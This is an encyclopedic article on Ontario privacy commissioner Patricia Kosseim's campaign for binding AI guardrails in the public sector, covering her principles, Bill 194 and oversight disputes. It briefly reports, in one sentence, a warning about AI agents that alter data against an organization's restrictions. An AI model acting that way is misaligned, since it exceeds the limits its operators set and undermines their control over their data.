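# Patricia Kosseim's calls for AI guardrails as Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner

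## Patricia Kosseim, her office and her concerns about AI

Patricia Kosseim is a Canadian lawyer who has been Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner since July 2020. She began a second term in 2025 and still holds the post as of December 2026. The commissioner oversees how the province's public bodies handle personal information and answer requests for government records. That work involves artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the AI systems that ministries, hospitals and police services now use depend on large amounts of personal data.

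Kosseim argues that public bodies should use AI only within "guardrails", her word for clear and binding limits. She wants the law to ban some uses outright, which she calls no-go zones. For all other uses, she wants independent oversight, meaning review and enforcement by a body that the government of the day does not control. Her own office is such a body, so she is partly arguing for expanding its role.

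Kosseim began her career in Montreal, practising health, human rights, privacy and employment law. She then held executive posts at Genome Canada and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which both fund research. There she developed national strategies on the legal, ethical and social issues raised by health research and genomics, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' profile *Patricia Kosseim*. She next spent more than a decade as senior general counsel at the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal counterpart of the office she now runs, before moving to the law firm Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt. An all-party panel of Ontario legislators unanimously recommended her for commissioner, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Ontario announces appointment of Information and Privacy Commissioner* (2020). Her genomics background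 shows in her writing on AI, which repeatedly uses genetic prediction as an example.

### What the office can and cannot do

The title Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) refers to both the officer and the office. It dates from 1987. The IPC's *Role and Mandate* explains that the legislature appoints the commissioner, who reports to it rather than to the government.

Three of the laws the IPC oversees matter most for AI. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers provincial institutions such as ministries, and a municipal version (MFIPPA) covers cities, school boards and local police services. The Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) applies to health care providers. The IPC also has authority over the records of children's aid societies and other child and family services, and smaller roles under the province's anti-racism and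 coroners' laws. Most private companies are outside its jurisdiction. In *The future of data privacy*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, Kosseim (2023) complained that no privacy law protected some Ontario employees, and that the province's privacy laws did not cover political parties or not-for-profit organizations.

In the same lecture she explained how the office works. If an institution refuses someone's request for records, that person can appeal to the IPC. Staff settle most appeals informally or by mediation. The few that remain go to an adjudicator, who can order the institution to release the records. The IPC also investigates privacy complaints and breaches. However, it can only comment on proposed laws and government programs, and most of what Kosseim has asked for on AI concerns these. A government may ignore the comments, or not ask for them. In March 2026 she urged the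 province to drop an overhaul of its transparency rules, and said that nobody in Premier Doug Ford's government had spoken with her office before unveiling it (Callan, 2026, *Watchdog urges Ontario to drop transparency overhaul before the 'ink is dry'*).

Some of her requests have become law. In the 2023 lecture, she asked for legislation requiring public institutions to assess privacy risks in advance and to report data breaches. Bill 194, which the legislature passed in November 2024, added both duties to FIPPA. Kosseim (2025) noted in *Privacy and the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a keynote to corporate privacy officers, that they bind provincial institutions from 1 July 2025. Under the first duty, institutions must prepare a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's risks to personal information, before anyone uses the system. This applies to any AI system that handles personal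 information. The assessment covers only the data. Kosseim has also asked for algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how a system's decisions may affect people, and wants institutions to carry out the two together.

Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* describes how the amendments also expanded the IPC's oversight powers, and how the government introduced similar reforms for municipalities in a 2026 budget bill, Bill 97. The office also handles access appeals. Ontarians made 84,400 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, and the IPC opened nearly 2,300 appeals, 32 percent more than the year before.

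The IPC also has limited power to enforce its orders. In September 2026 it said that institutions were disobeying them more often than in the past and that it had no power to take a freedom-of-information order to court, as Woodward reported in *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders* (2026). It does have that power for personal health information and for information about child service providers, and its counterpart in British Columbia also has it for freedom of information. The IPC pointed out that wilful disobedience is an offence, which it called a strong incentive to comply. But in one case Woodward describes, the IPC had ordered the Ministry of Labour to answer nine requests about a job-training fund by 21 August, and a month later the ministry had not responded. The government said it would continue to meet its obligations under FIPPA. Records about a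 ministry's algorithm are government records like any others, so a ministry could also fail to respond to an order to release them.

### Her warnings about AI, 2022 to 2025

Kosseim set out her fears at length in mid-2022 in "Privacy and Humanity on the Brink", a post on the blog of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The post is unusually personal for a regulator. She recalled the dread she had felt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a United Nations climate report and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She wrote that she had felt equally fatalistic after reading *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers what will happen to the human species when information technology meets biotechnology.

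Kosseim warned of a loss of human agency, people's capacity to decide for themselves what is best. She asked at what point software stops merely predicting what a person will probably do, based on data about many people, and starts nudging the person to act differently. In one of her examples, an algorithm forecasts that a child will do poorly, so the school puts the child in a less demanding stream. The child never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong, and the algorithm looks accurate on paper. She asked similar questions about political messages tailored to a voter's inferred leanings, scores that rate how likely someone is to commit a crime, and genetic forecasts of illness and death. She also worried that the genetic forecasts would deprive people of their right not to know.

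She posed these as questions and gave no evidence in the post that Ontario's schools or courts were already doing such things. She acknowledged that her own children did not seem to mind targeted advertisements and film suggestions. Her requests to the province were fairly modest by comparison. She asked it to recognize harms to both groups and individuals, support research on how profiling affects children, and govern its own use of AI within limits the public finds acceptable.

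In her March 2023 lecture, Kosseim cited more evidence. An algorithm meant to predict which patients in American hospitals would need extensive care favoured white patients over Black ones. Another, which American courts used, produced twice as many false predictions of reoffending for Black offenders as for white ones. Amazon's recruitment software had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and was biased against women. She named no Ontario institution among these cases. She also looked further ahead than before, describing helmets with brain sensors that some Chinese companies require workers to wear and raising "cognitive liberty", the idea that people should have a right to refuse access to their brains.

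In that lecture she called AI an "existential threat" to humans as beings with free will. The phrase usually refers to extinction, and two months later she also took up that meaning. Speaking on a panel at a privacy conference on 26 May, Kosseim (2023) recalled that her blog post had compared the future of AI with global warming and potential nuclear war. She asked whether this was an exaggeration, and said that regulators who cry wolf lose their credibility. She answered mostly by citing other people's warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, had left Google to speak freely and thought it conceivable that AI could wipe out humanity. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Harari feared that machines able to produce stories and imitate intimacy would take over human culture.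 OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had just proposed an international inspection agency for superintelligent AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

OpenAI had also suggested that systems below a certain level of capability should escape burdensome regulation, but Kosseim disagreed. She wanted national and international bans on dangerous uses and, just as urgently, local rules for the uses that society chooses to permit. The difference matters because software that sorts pupils or assesses bail would fall far below any threshold designed for superintelligence. The day before, she and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which works against discrimination in the province, had issued a joint statement asking the government for guardrails on the public sector's use of AI.

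Her two kinds of worry need different evidence. Bias in a bail tool does not show that machines will escape human control, and a welfare office can't use Hinton's fears to decide how to buy software. The case for local rules does not depend on the larger fear, because it is based on errors and biases that researchers have already measured.

By January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's public release, false content had become a higher priority for Kosseim. In Global News' *Ontario privacy commissioner feels urgency to address 'Wild West' risks of AI*, she said that a chatbot's answer was nothing like the curated material a librarian would supply, because the user could not tell where it came from or how the system had made it. She described this as the "Wild West". She also spoke of deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people and events. A fake picture of an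 explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market. She argued that the point of binding, enforceable rules is to make organizations pay attention before they deploy a system, rather than to punish them afterwards. A spokesperson for the responsible ministry replied that a working group of experts was already advising the province and would help keep the government's use of AI responsible and transparent. This did not address her argument for binding rules, since a working group can only advise.

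In *The IPC*, an October keynote, Kosseim (2024) quoted the Norwegian peace laureate Christian Lange, who called technology "a useful servant but a dangerous master" in 1921. In May 2025, she told another conference that a world driven by AI "may feel very scary and overwhelming at times", Duball reports in *Kosseim reflects on state of play ahead of second Ontario IPC term*.

The keynote of 27 May 2025 was more sober and did not mention extinction. Kosseim began with the advantages of AI, including a Norwegian chatbot that resolves up to 80 percent of enquiries about social benefits without a civil servant. She then turned to bias. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, give systematically different answers depending on the names or dialects in a user's text. In France, human rights organizations had gone to court over algorithms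 for detecting welfare fraud, alleging that they targeted single mothers and disabled people.

Her newer concern was political. Until 2024, she said, governments had been converging on similar principles for safe and trustworthy AI, and her office had contributed to that work. Since then, a "wedge" had opened. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety within days of taking office. The United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement, which more than 60 countries, including Canada, had endorsed. California's safety bills had been vetoed, and industry groups were pressing Europe to weaken its rules.

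Kosseim argued that clear rules help innovation because people will not accept systems they distrust. She was answering the view that a province which regulates early will lose investment to places that don't. Ontario had nearly 400 AI firms and more than $1.5 billion in venture capital at stake, according to its 2025 budget. To support her argument, Kosseim cited an Edelman survey in which only 31 percent of Canadians trusted AI, 19 points below the global average. The survey shows a lack of trust, but it is weaker support for her remedy because low trust alone does not show that regulation would raise it.

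### Her podcast and her office's plans

Kosseim also hosts a podcast, *Info Matters*, which had reached 44 episodes by mid-2026. She interviews people who work with the technology or study it. According to its *Info Matters Podcast* page, the IPC does not endorse what guests say unless it states otherwise.

Some of the podcast's guests have been Kosseim's own staff. She discussed strategic foresight, a method of planning for several plausible futures, with her assistant commissioner, Eric Ward, who had worked on the subject for the federal government. They talked about the future of policing and how a regulator might prepare for technologies that police have not yet adopted. In March 2023 she discussed predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime, with Christopher Parsons, who had joined the IPC as a technology adviser from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of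 Toronto. According to the episode's description on the podcast directory Chartable, such forecasts could make crime reduction more efficient, and the episode covers the risks to privacy and other human rights and ways to reduce them.

Health care is the other recurring subject. The 28 May 2026 episode of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's podcast covered AI, data analytics and federated learning, a technique for training a model on records held by several institutions without gathering them in one place. In her introduction, Kosseim described the promise of more connected and responsive care and the questions it raises.

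Policing and health are also two of the four priorities she chose for her first term, along with modern government and the digital lives of children. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Strategic Priorities 2021-2025* (2021) followed a consultation that drew 59 submissions. AI had no heading of its own. For government, the IPC proposed to help develop templates for algorithmic impact assessments. Under health, it included the opportunities and risks of machine learning. For police, it promised to work with others on "the necessary guardrails" for new technologies, so her office was using the word well before ChatGPT. The IPC kept policing as a priority although it drew the fewest comments in the consultation. Those who did comment thought it important, especially for marginalized communities.

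AI had become more prominent by the end of Kosseim's term. In her annual report for 2024, *From Vision to Impact*, she put the responsible use of AI by public institutions first among the areas where her office had made progress over five years.

The strategic plan for 2026–30 keeps the same four fields. Law Times' *Privacy commissioner will focus more on real-world impact under 2026–30 strategic plan* lists among its aims strong governance frameworks to hold governments accountable and guardrails for "next-generation technologies" in law enforcement. None of the listed aims mentions AI by name. The IPC does acknowledge a period of "digital intensification", and *IPC Releases 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, from AMCTO, the association of Ontario's municipal managers and clerks, notes that the IPC has added innovation to its values. This fits Kosseim's May 2025 argument that good rules and innovation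 go together. The plan commits only the IPC, which can design guardrails and publish them as guidance. Writing them into law is up to the legislature and the government.

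## The principles she wants every AI system to meet

Most of the guardrails Kosseim's office has published so far are principles she wrote with other regulators. The IPC and OHRC issued the main set, *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 January 2026. Under these principles, an AI system must be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, human rights affirming, transparent and accountable.

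### How the principles developed

The joint statement of 25 May 2023 already covered five of the six subjects. In it, the IPC and OHRC praised a framework and draft principles that the province had proposed in 2021, but asked for a "binding set of robust and granular rules" addressing safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. They noted that neither the European Union's proposed AI law nor the federal bill then before Parliament would cover Ontario's public sector. Validity and reliability joined the list later, although the two bodies had already warned that every other risk grows when nobody tests a system properly before and after adopting it.

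In December 2023, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial (FPT) privacy regulators issued nine principles for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code on request. Ontario took part, as the IPC announced in *Ontario joins Canada's privacy regulators to launch principles* (2023). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the full text as *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023). The principles cover private companies and public bodies, with separate advice for those that build the systems and those that use them.

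Much of the text restates familiar privacy rules, such as having legal authority to collect information and collecting no more than necessary, but some of it goes further. The regulators treat an AI system's inference about an identifiable person as a new collection of personal information. So a shop that uses a model to guess that a customer is pregnant has collected that information and needs legal authority for it, even though she never supplied it. The regulators also want evidence that a generative tool is necessary and likely to work, not just potentially useful, before an organization uses it.

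The December text gives particular attention to vulnerable groups. Developers should check their training data for historical bias, and organizations may need to review a system's outputs more closely in fields such as health care, policing, housing and employment. The regulators considered children at especially high risk because they may be less able to spot false or biased information, and because a system that reflects a narrow view of the world could limit their agency. Kosseim had raised a similar worry in 2022 with her example of an algorithm steering a pupil into an easier stream.

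The regulators also named no-go zones. These include profiling that may lead to discrimination contrary to human rights law, and uses of personal information that are likely to cause significant harm. An organization that finds itself in one should stop. The regulators then suggested some uses of generative AI that might join the list:

- making deepfakes for malicious purposes, such as getting past an identity check or creating intimate images of someone without consent;
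- using chatbots to deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information;
- generating and publishing false or defamatory information about a person.

They cautioned that nobody had yet made firm legal rulings on these uses and that the list would not bind future investigations. The January 2026 principles contain no list of prohibited uses, although Kosseim wants the law to ban some.

### What the six principles require

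The IPC and OHRC took their definition of an AI system from the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which Bill 194 created. It covers any machine-based system that draws inferences from its input to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the government can add other kinds of system by regulation. The definition is broad enough to cover spam filters as well as chatbots.

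The principles apply throughout a system's life, which the IPC and OHRC divide into five stages: design (including gathering data and building the model), verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and decommissioning. At each stage, an institution should assess the system against the relevant principles. All six are equally important.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 rent subsidies to give out and 5,000 applicants. It buys a model that ranks households by their predicted risk of losing their home, and staff offer subsidies from the top down. The vendor trained the model on another city's eviction records. A ranking is a recommendation, so the definition covers the model even if a clerk approves every offer.

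Before launching the system, the city must check whether its predictions are valid and reliable. To be **valid**, a system must meet independent testing standards, and the institution needs objective evidence that it does what this particular use requires. To be **reliable**, it must perform consistently over a specified period in the settings where it will be used. *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, a January 2026 letter from Kosseim and the OHRC's chief commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, to the head of Ontario's public service, says institutions must verify performance independently and not rely on a vendor's assurances. The city would not meet this requirement if its only evidence were the vendor's good results elsewhere. It could instead run the model on its own past applicants, compare the predictions with what happened to them, and repeat the test at intervals after launch.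 It would also have to check its application data, because even a sound model will produce bad rankings from incomplete or outdated income data.

A model can predict well in testing and still do harm later. To keep a system **safe**, institutions should monitor its effects on human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment, and protect it against cyberattacks. The system must also make unexpected outputs evident. Suppose a large employer closes, and the city's model, which relies on last year's income, puts the laid-off workers near the bottom of the list. If nobody notices for six months, the city has failed to meet this principle. Once staff notice, they should switch the model off, temporarily or permanently, and review the harm to the people it ranked wrongly. The city would also need a new assessment before using the scores for anything else, such as choosing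 which tenants to investigate for fraud.

After decommissioning the model, the city should still keep the system, the data and the old rankings as the law requires, so that it can explain past decisions and work out whom the errors affected. Without those records, a family that the model wrongly ranked 3,000th might never learn of the mistake.

To make the system **privacy protective**, the city has to build in much of the protection at the design stage. It needs clear legal authority for the personal information it feeds into the model, and should use only what the purpose requires. If the vendor proposes adding police call-outs because they improve the predictions slightly, that does not give the city authority to use them. Where possible, the city should use de-identified data or synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. It should tell applicants that it is using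 their information and why, and where appropriate let them see and correct it, including anything the model has generated about them. In a note, the IPC and OHRC acknowledge that AI strains the usual privacy rules because the systems need large amounts of data, developers reuse information for training, and a model may retain what it learned after someone deletes the data.

The IPC and OHRC also place human review under the privacy principle. They say people should have at least a right of review for automated decisions that are not high-risk. For high-risk decisions that can materially affect their well-being, people should be able to opt out and have a human decide. A rent subsidy can determine whether a family keeps its home, so the city's applicants would have a good claim to the opt-out. But the document does not define high risk, and an opt-out is hard to apply to a ranking. An applicant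 who opts out still competes for the same 1,000 subsidies, so a caseworker would have to fit that person into the model's list. The city might also argue that its process is not automated, since a clerk approves each offer.

To make a system **human rights affirming**, institutions must prevent and remedy discrimination in its results, even if it applies the same formula to everyone. The IPC and OHRC warn them against using AI uniformly with diverse groups. In the example, recent immigrants who rent rooms without a lease might rarely appear in eviction records. The model would rate them as secure and rank them low, even though it never used anyone's origin as an input. The city should look for such gaps in the training data during design, and keep checking the results for each group once the system is running. To do so, it may have to ask applicants about their origin or disabilities, which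 conflicts with collecting as little information as possible. The IPC and OHRC ask for both and give no method for balancing them.

Public bodies must also respect rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, such as freedom of assembly. They must not use AI to "unduly target" people who take part in social movements or subject marginalized communities to excessive surveillance. These prohibitions are the closest the January 2026 principles come to a no-go zone.

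To be **transparent**, the city has to tell applicants that it uses a model and publish a plain-language account of where the data came from, what the system is for and how it may affect people. That account should cover the system from design to retirement. Staff must understand why errors may occur and be able to explain to an applicant how and why the model ranked her 1,400th. They also need technical records, such as the type of algorithm, the training data and monitoring results, so that someone can trace what happened. If the vendor will not reveal how the model weighs income against unpaid rent, the city fails this principle even if the rankings are accurate. The regulators were more lenient in December 2023. They asked developers to disclose when a system's outputs were not explainable, and asked organizations to consider whether using it was still appropriate.

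Being **accountable** means particular people answer for the system. Before starting, the city should assess the system's effects on privacy and human rights and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. It should name someone with the power to pause or retire the model, and keep a "human in the loop" who can intervene while it runs. It should also record its design choices, such as using evictions as the measure of need. When a choice affects a particular group, the city should inform that group and let it challenge both the choice and the resulting rankings. An organization representing immigrant tenants could then contest the use of eviction records, which would be more effective than each rejected applicant disputing a score.

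Staff should also be protected from reprisal when they report problems to an independent oversight body, as a caseworker might after discovering that the city skipped its tests. The IPC and OHRC want such a body to have authority to enforce all six principles and order corrections, but they cannot give themselves that authority by publishing a document.

None of the six principles directly addresses whether the city should use AI for this task at all. The December 2023 principles do, through their necessity test, and the Ontario government's AI directive requires any use by ministries and provincial agencies to be justified and proportionate. Kosseim and DeGuire acknowledged in their letter that they had no separate principle of beneficial purpose, and wrote that the public interest underlies all six. A city could still satisfy all six principles with a model that does little better than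 a simple points system based on income and rent.

### The 2026 resolution on health care

The FPT regulators applied the same six principles to medicine in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), which they adopted in Ottawa on 15 September 2026 and announced on 29 October. The IPC joined this resolution as well; the news release carried by Yukon's Information and Privacy Commissioner (2026) quotes Kosseim and lists her office as a media contact. She said that AI could relieve physicians of administrative work but increased the risk of unauthorized use of health information and of biases against marginalized groups.

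The regulators cited Ontario's principles among the guidance they were building on, along with work from Alberta, British Columbia and Yukon. The IPC had already applied the six principles to health care in its guidance on AI scribes, software that drafts clinicians' notes, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner publishes new guidance for AI scribes in healthcare sector*.

The regulators warned that a health care model trained on data with too few patients from a minority group may produce false diagnoses or unsuitable treatment plans for them. They therefore made demands of developers as well as health care providers. Developers should know where their training data came from and that the source was lawful, make the most protective privacy settings the default, and allow audits and routine testing in real conditions. They should also give their clients and their clients' users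 a way to challenge the system's output. For research, the regulators asked for more detailed national ethics policies on AI studies with human participants, and better training for the boards that review them.

They also asked governments to pass laws that would require AI systems in health to meet the six principles, and require everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems to set up a framework for governing them. They asked each government to consult its privacy regulator while drafting the rules.

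### Legal force

Ontario's institutions do not have to adopt the January 2026 principles, which the law firm DLA Piper describes as non-binding in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026). Another firm, Torys, advised in *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) that they do not necessarily add legal obligations. However, the IPC and OHRC wrote that the principles "will ground our assessment" of whether an institution's use of AI meets its privacy and human rights obligations. Torys also warned public-sector suppliers that their customers may pass these expectations on to them. In the example, the city could use its contract with the vendor to secure the right to test and explain the model.

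Nobody can enforce these principles, so they may change little, and Kosseim has made much the same criticism of other people's principles. In the IPC's annual report for 2023, she called on the government to provide a "robust, granular, and binding framework". Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence* reports that in January 2026 she complained that the government had only "high-level principles" for AI and hoped that binding regulations would come soon. Yet in the release announcing her own set, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use of AI* (2026), she said that it established "the necessary guardrails", a term she usually uses for binding rules.

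Her principles are also general. They require independent testing standards but name none, and they set no threshold for accuracy or bias. A city that tests its model thoroughly every year and one that runs a single brief check could both claim to comply. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid in a document that covers both spam filters and housing decisions.

The principles interpret laws already in force. Kosseim told Global News that she and DeGuire felt it was urgent to remind institutions of their "existing obligations". The FPT regulators wrote in 2023 that applicable privacy law already required many of the things they said organizations "should" do. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, noted that the IPC and OHRC will have to deal with complaints about AI whether or not the government finishes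 its regulations under EDSTA. In her view, the principles set out for institutions what the two bodies expect of a system that complies with the law. The IPC had already looked into exam-monitoring software, AI scribes and campus vending machines that detect faces.

This answer is convincing for some of the principles. If the hypothetical city fed police records into its model without legal authority, an applicant could already complain to the IPC under MFIPPA. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. The answer is weaker for the opt-out and the whistleblower protections, for which the IPC and OHRC cite no statute. If the city refused to have a person rank her application instead of the model, the applicant could point out that it was ignoring the IPC's advice, but she would need some other legal ground to force it to comply.

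## Whether AI rules belong in law: Bill 194 and federal reform

Ontario's government started work on AI rules before Kosseim became commissioner. It consulted on a digital and data strategy in 2019 and later published draft principles for the ethical use of AI. In May 2021, it asked for comments on a Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework, which made three commitments: no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. The government's Ontario Digital Service was to review the comments, according to Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

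Kosseim offered the government advice on developing its own framework in an open letter to the president of the Treasury Board on 4 June 2021, and enclosed her office's response (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *Consultation*, 2021). The Ottawa Business Journal later credited her with creating the framework alongside privacy and technology experts, but the 2021 documents do not support this.

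That response, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), contained 14 suggestions, including that the province should define what it meant by AI. The IPC wrote that software checking a benefit application against fixed criteria is an algorithm but probably not AI. It did not take a side on whether the framework should cover such software. Broad rules would give people the same rights whatever technology made the decision, while narrow rules could be more specific.

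The province had proposed letting people challenge biased decisions. The IPC wanted them to be able to challenge any error, and also the choice to use AI at all. To do so, the public would need to know each system's purpose and whether the system was achieving it. The IPC also wanted a new risk assessment whenever a system's use changed. For example, police might assess facial recognition for use in a high-security building and later extend it to general surveillance, which carries different risks.

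Two of Kosseim's later demands appear in the response in a milder form. The province was considering bans on AI where vulnerable groups faced extremely high risk. The IPC suggested extending them to uses that could seriously harm the human rights of all Ontarians, and noted that a ban could be temporary, like California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. It also wanted an independent overseer that could audit systems on its own initiative and hear individual complaints, because people who receive a bad decision can't be expected to uncover a system-wide bias alone. The IPC offered to help design this arrangement with other bodies, including the OHRC and the provincial ombudsman, but did not claim the overseer's role for itself.

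None of the 14 suggestions was to put the framework into a statute. Three years later, that was one of her main demands.

### What Bill 194 leaves to cabinet

The government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. Its news release, *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024), posted on Ernie Hardeman MPP's website, presented the bill as groundwork for the responsible use of AI.

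The AI provisions take up only four sections of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024). An institution bound by section 5 must inform the public about its use of AI, set up an accountability framework, take steps to manage risks, follow any further requirements and avoid prohibited uses. An institution bound by section 6 must disclose information about its use of AI and make sure a person oversees it. Neither section binds an institution until cabinet decides by regulation which institutions have these duties, in what circumstances, and what the duties involve. The minister can add technical standards.

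Cabinet may regulate cities under EDSTA's AI sections, along with provincial institutions, school boards and children's aid societies. Until it names cities and describes the circumstances covered, the hypothetical city that ranks applicants for rent subsidies has no duties under those sections. Cabinet could later require the city to publish an account of its model, or ban such rankings altogether. But under section 13 a failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision, so a breach would not by itself undo the rankings. The Act also sets no penalties and creates no duty of care on which a rejected family could sue.

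### What Kosseim asked for and what passed

Kosseim sent her objections to the legislature on 24 June in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024). Her main requests on AI compare with the final Act as follows.

| Request | EDSTA as passed |
|---|---|
| A purpose clause and the six principles in the statute | Neither |
| Stricter rules for riskier systems | Cabinet may prescribe steps to manage risk, but the Act has no risk levels |
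| A list of banned uses, which cabinet could extend | Cabinet may ban uses, but the Act has no list |
| An explicit role for the IPC | No mention of the IPC |
| Public consultation before cabinet makes regulations | No such duty |

The bill's preamble mentioned privacy and independent oversight, but the IPC replied that a preamble has no legal force of its own and that courts interpret preambles inconsistently. A purpose clause would give institutions and judges firmer guidance on how to read the regulations that followed.

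The IPC suggested that Ontario consider a list of banned uses similar to the one in the European Union's AI Act. The examples it cited included subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm, social scores that lead to unfair treatment, facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and predictions based solely on profiling that a person will commit a crime. It argued that Ontarians already reject such uses and are very unlikely to change their minds, so there was no reason to wait for a regulation.

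In her remarks to the committee studying the bill, *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Kosseim asked legislators to concentrate on four of her AI recommendations: the purpose clause, the principles, the prohibitions and the role for her office. She did not include the risk-based approach. She said that the OHRC, the Law Commission of Ontario, the Ontario Bar Association and Teresa Scassa also wanted guardrails in the statute. Law360 Canada's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* reports that the Law Commission had separately told the province that the bill was too brief and lacked key provisions on AI.

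Singh (2024) reports in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* that, according to the law firm Fasken, the only significant amendment to the bill made clear that the Act would not cover the Legislative Assembly. After the bill passed, Kosseim wrote that it "missed the opportunity" to secure public trust. In her May 2025 keynote, she said that none of the IPC's recommendations had made it into EDSTA's wording and called the Act "no more than an empty shell". On AI, the comparison above supports both points. She also called the Act a "highly laudable" initiative and acknowledged that it gave the government a basis for creating no-go zones.

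### The government's AI directive

In the same speech, Kosseim said the government's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which applies to ministries and provincial agencies, contained principles that "borrow heavily from the IPC's recommendations". The directive covers much the same topics as her six principles, including reliability, privacy, human rights and transparency.

It is hard to tell how much the government's directive drew on Kosseim's principles. She noted that the directive also resembled the federal government's principles for its own public service. The province had published draft principles before Bill 194, and Kosseim had told the legislative committee that her six principles were in keeping with that draft framework. She and the government had been commenting on each other's drafts since 2021, so they may have arrived at similar lists together.

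The directive is stricter than her principles on whether to use AI at all. In their January 2026 letter, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission quoted the directive's call for a "problem-first, rather than technology-first, approach". They considered their own principles more specific on testing, harm and explanation, and recommended that institutions use both documents.

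The government and Kosseim mostly agree on how institutions should use AI, but they disagree about how firmly to bind them to those practices. The government's directive does not bind cities, hospitals or school boards, and cabinet can rewrite it without a vote in the legislature.

### The case for leaving the details to regulation

The government's approach rests on enabling legislation, a law that mainly grants powers to make rules later. An analyst at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, summarized the reasoning in *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026): the law stays in place, while the government can refine the requirements as technologies and risks change. The analyst also recommended phasing in the rules and aligning them with existing privacy and cyber security frameworks.

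There are good reasons to put detailed AI rules in regulations rather than in a statute. Amending a statute takes a bill and time in the legislature, which was in recess from before Kosseim's June 2024 submission until 21 October. Cabinet can amend a regulation much more quickly. The technology has also changed since 2024. In April 2026 Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, warned about AI agents that alter data against an organization's restrictions (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). A detailed statute from 2024 might have dealt with such agents badly. A ban worded too broadly could also stop a harmless hospital system until legislators found time to correct the wording.

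Leaving room for innovation also matters, because the government wants to use more AI itself. According to Kosseim's summary, its 2025 budget listed uses such as predicting risks to air and water quality, mapping soil and running chatbots. It makes little sense to put a soil-mapping tool through the same procedure as software that decides who gets housing, and regulations can treat them differently.

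The IPC conceded that leaving rules to regulation was "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". In *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), the Ontario Bar Association commended the government for acting on AI and looked forward to commenting on the regulations, "where many details will surface".

Kosseim wanted the legislature to set only general principles and a short list of bans, and cabinet to fill in the rest. The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep testing methods and reporting forms out of the statute, but a weaker reason to keep out a ban on social scoring. A better objection is that general principles in a statute would not specify how accurate the city's rankings had to be. Her answer was that regulations and technical standards would supply the details, so institutions would still depend on cabinet to write them.

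The argument from speed has also weakened, because Cabinet gained the power to regulate AI in early 2025 and had not used it more than a year and a half later.

### Who should oversee the rules

Kosseim also objected that EDSTA has the government both make the rules for public bodies, including its own ministries, and supervise compliance, a problem that even excellent cabinet regulations would not fix. In its 2024 submission, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario called this a "self-governing model". A ministry under pressure to cut costs with AI might be too lenient with itself. Kosseim told the committee that Quebec's privacy law, the federal Bill C-27, a new Alberta bill and Ontario's own 2021 white paper on privacy all provided for an independent privacy commissioner to oversee the use of personal information in automated decisions.

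However, the clause she proposed for this stated only that the IPC would keep its existing powers under FIPPA, MFIPPA and other laws when dealing with bodies subject to EDSTA. It would not have given the IPC authority over AI that uses no personal information, or let it enforce all six principles. Since section 14 already gives other Acts priority over EDSTA in a conflict, the clause would mainly have removed doubt about those existing powers. The wider authority would have had to come from the principles she wanted in the statute, one of which calls for an independent body that can order corrections.

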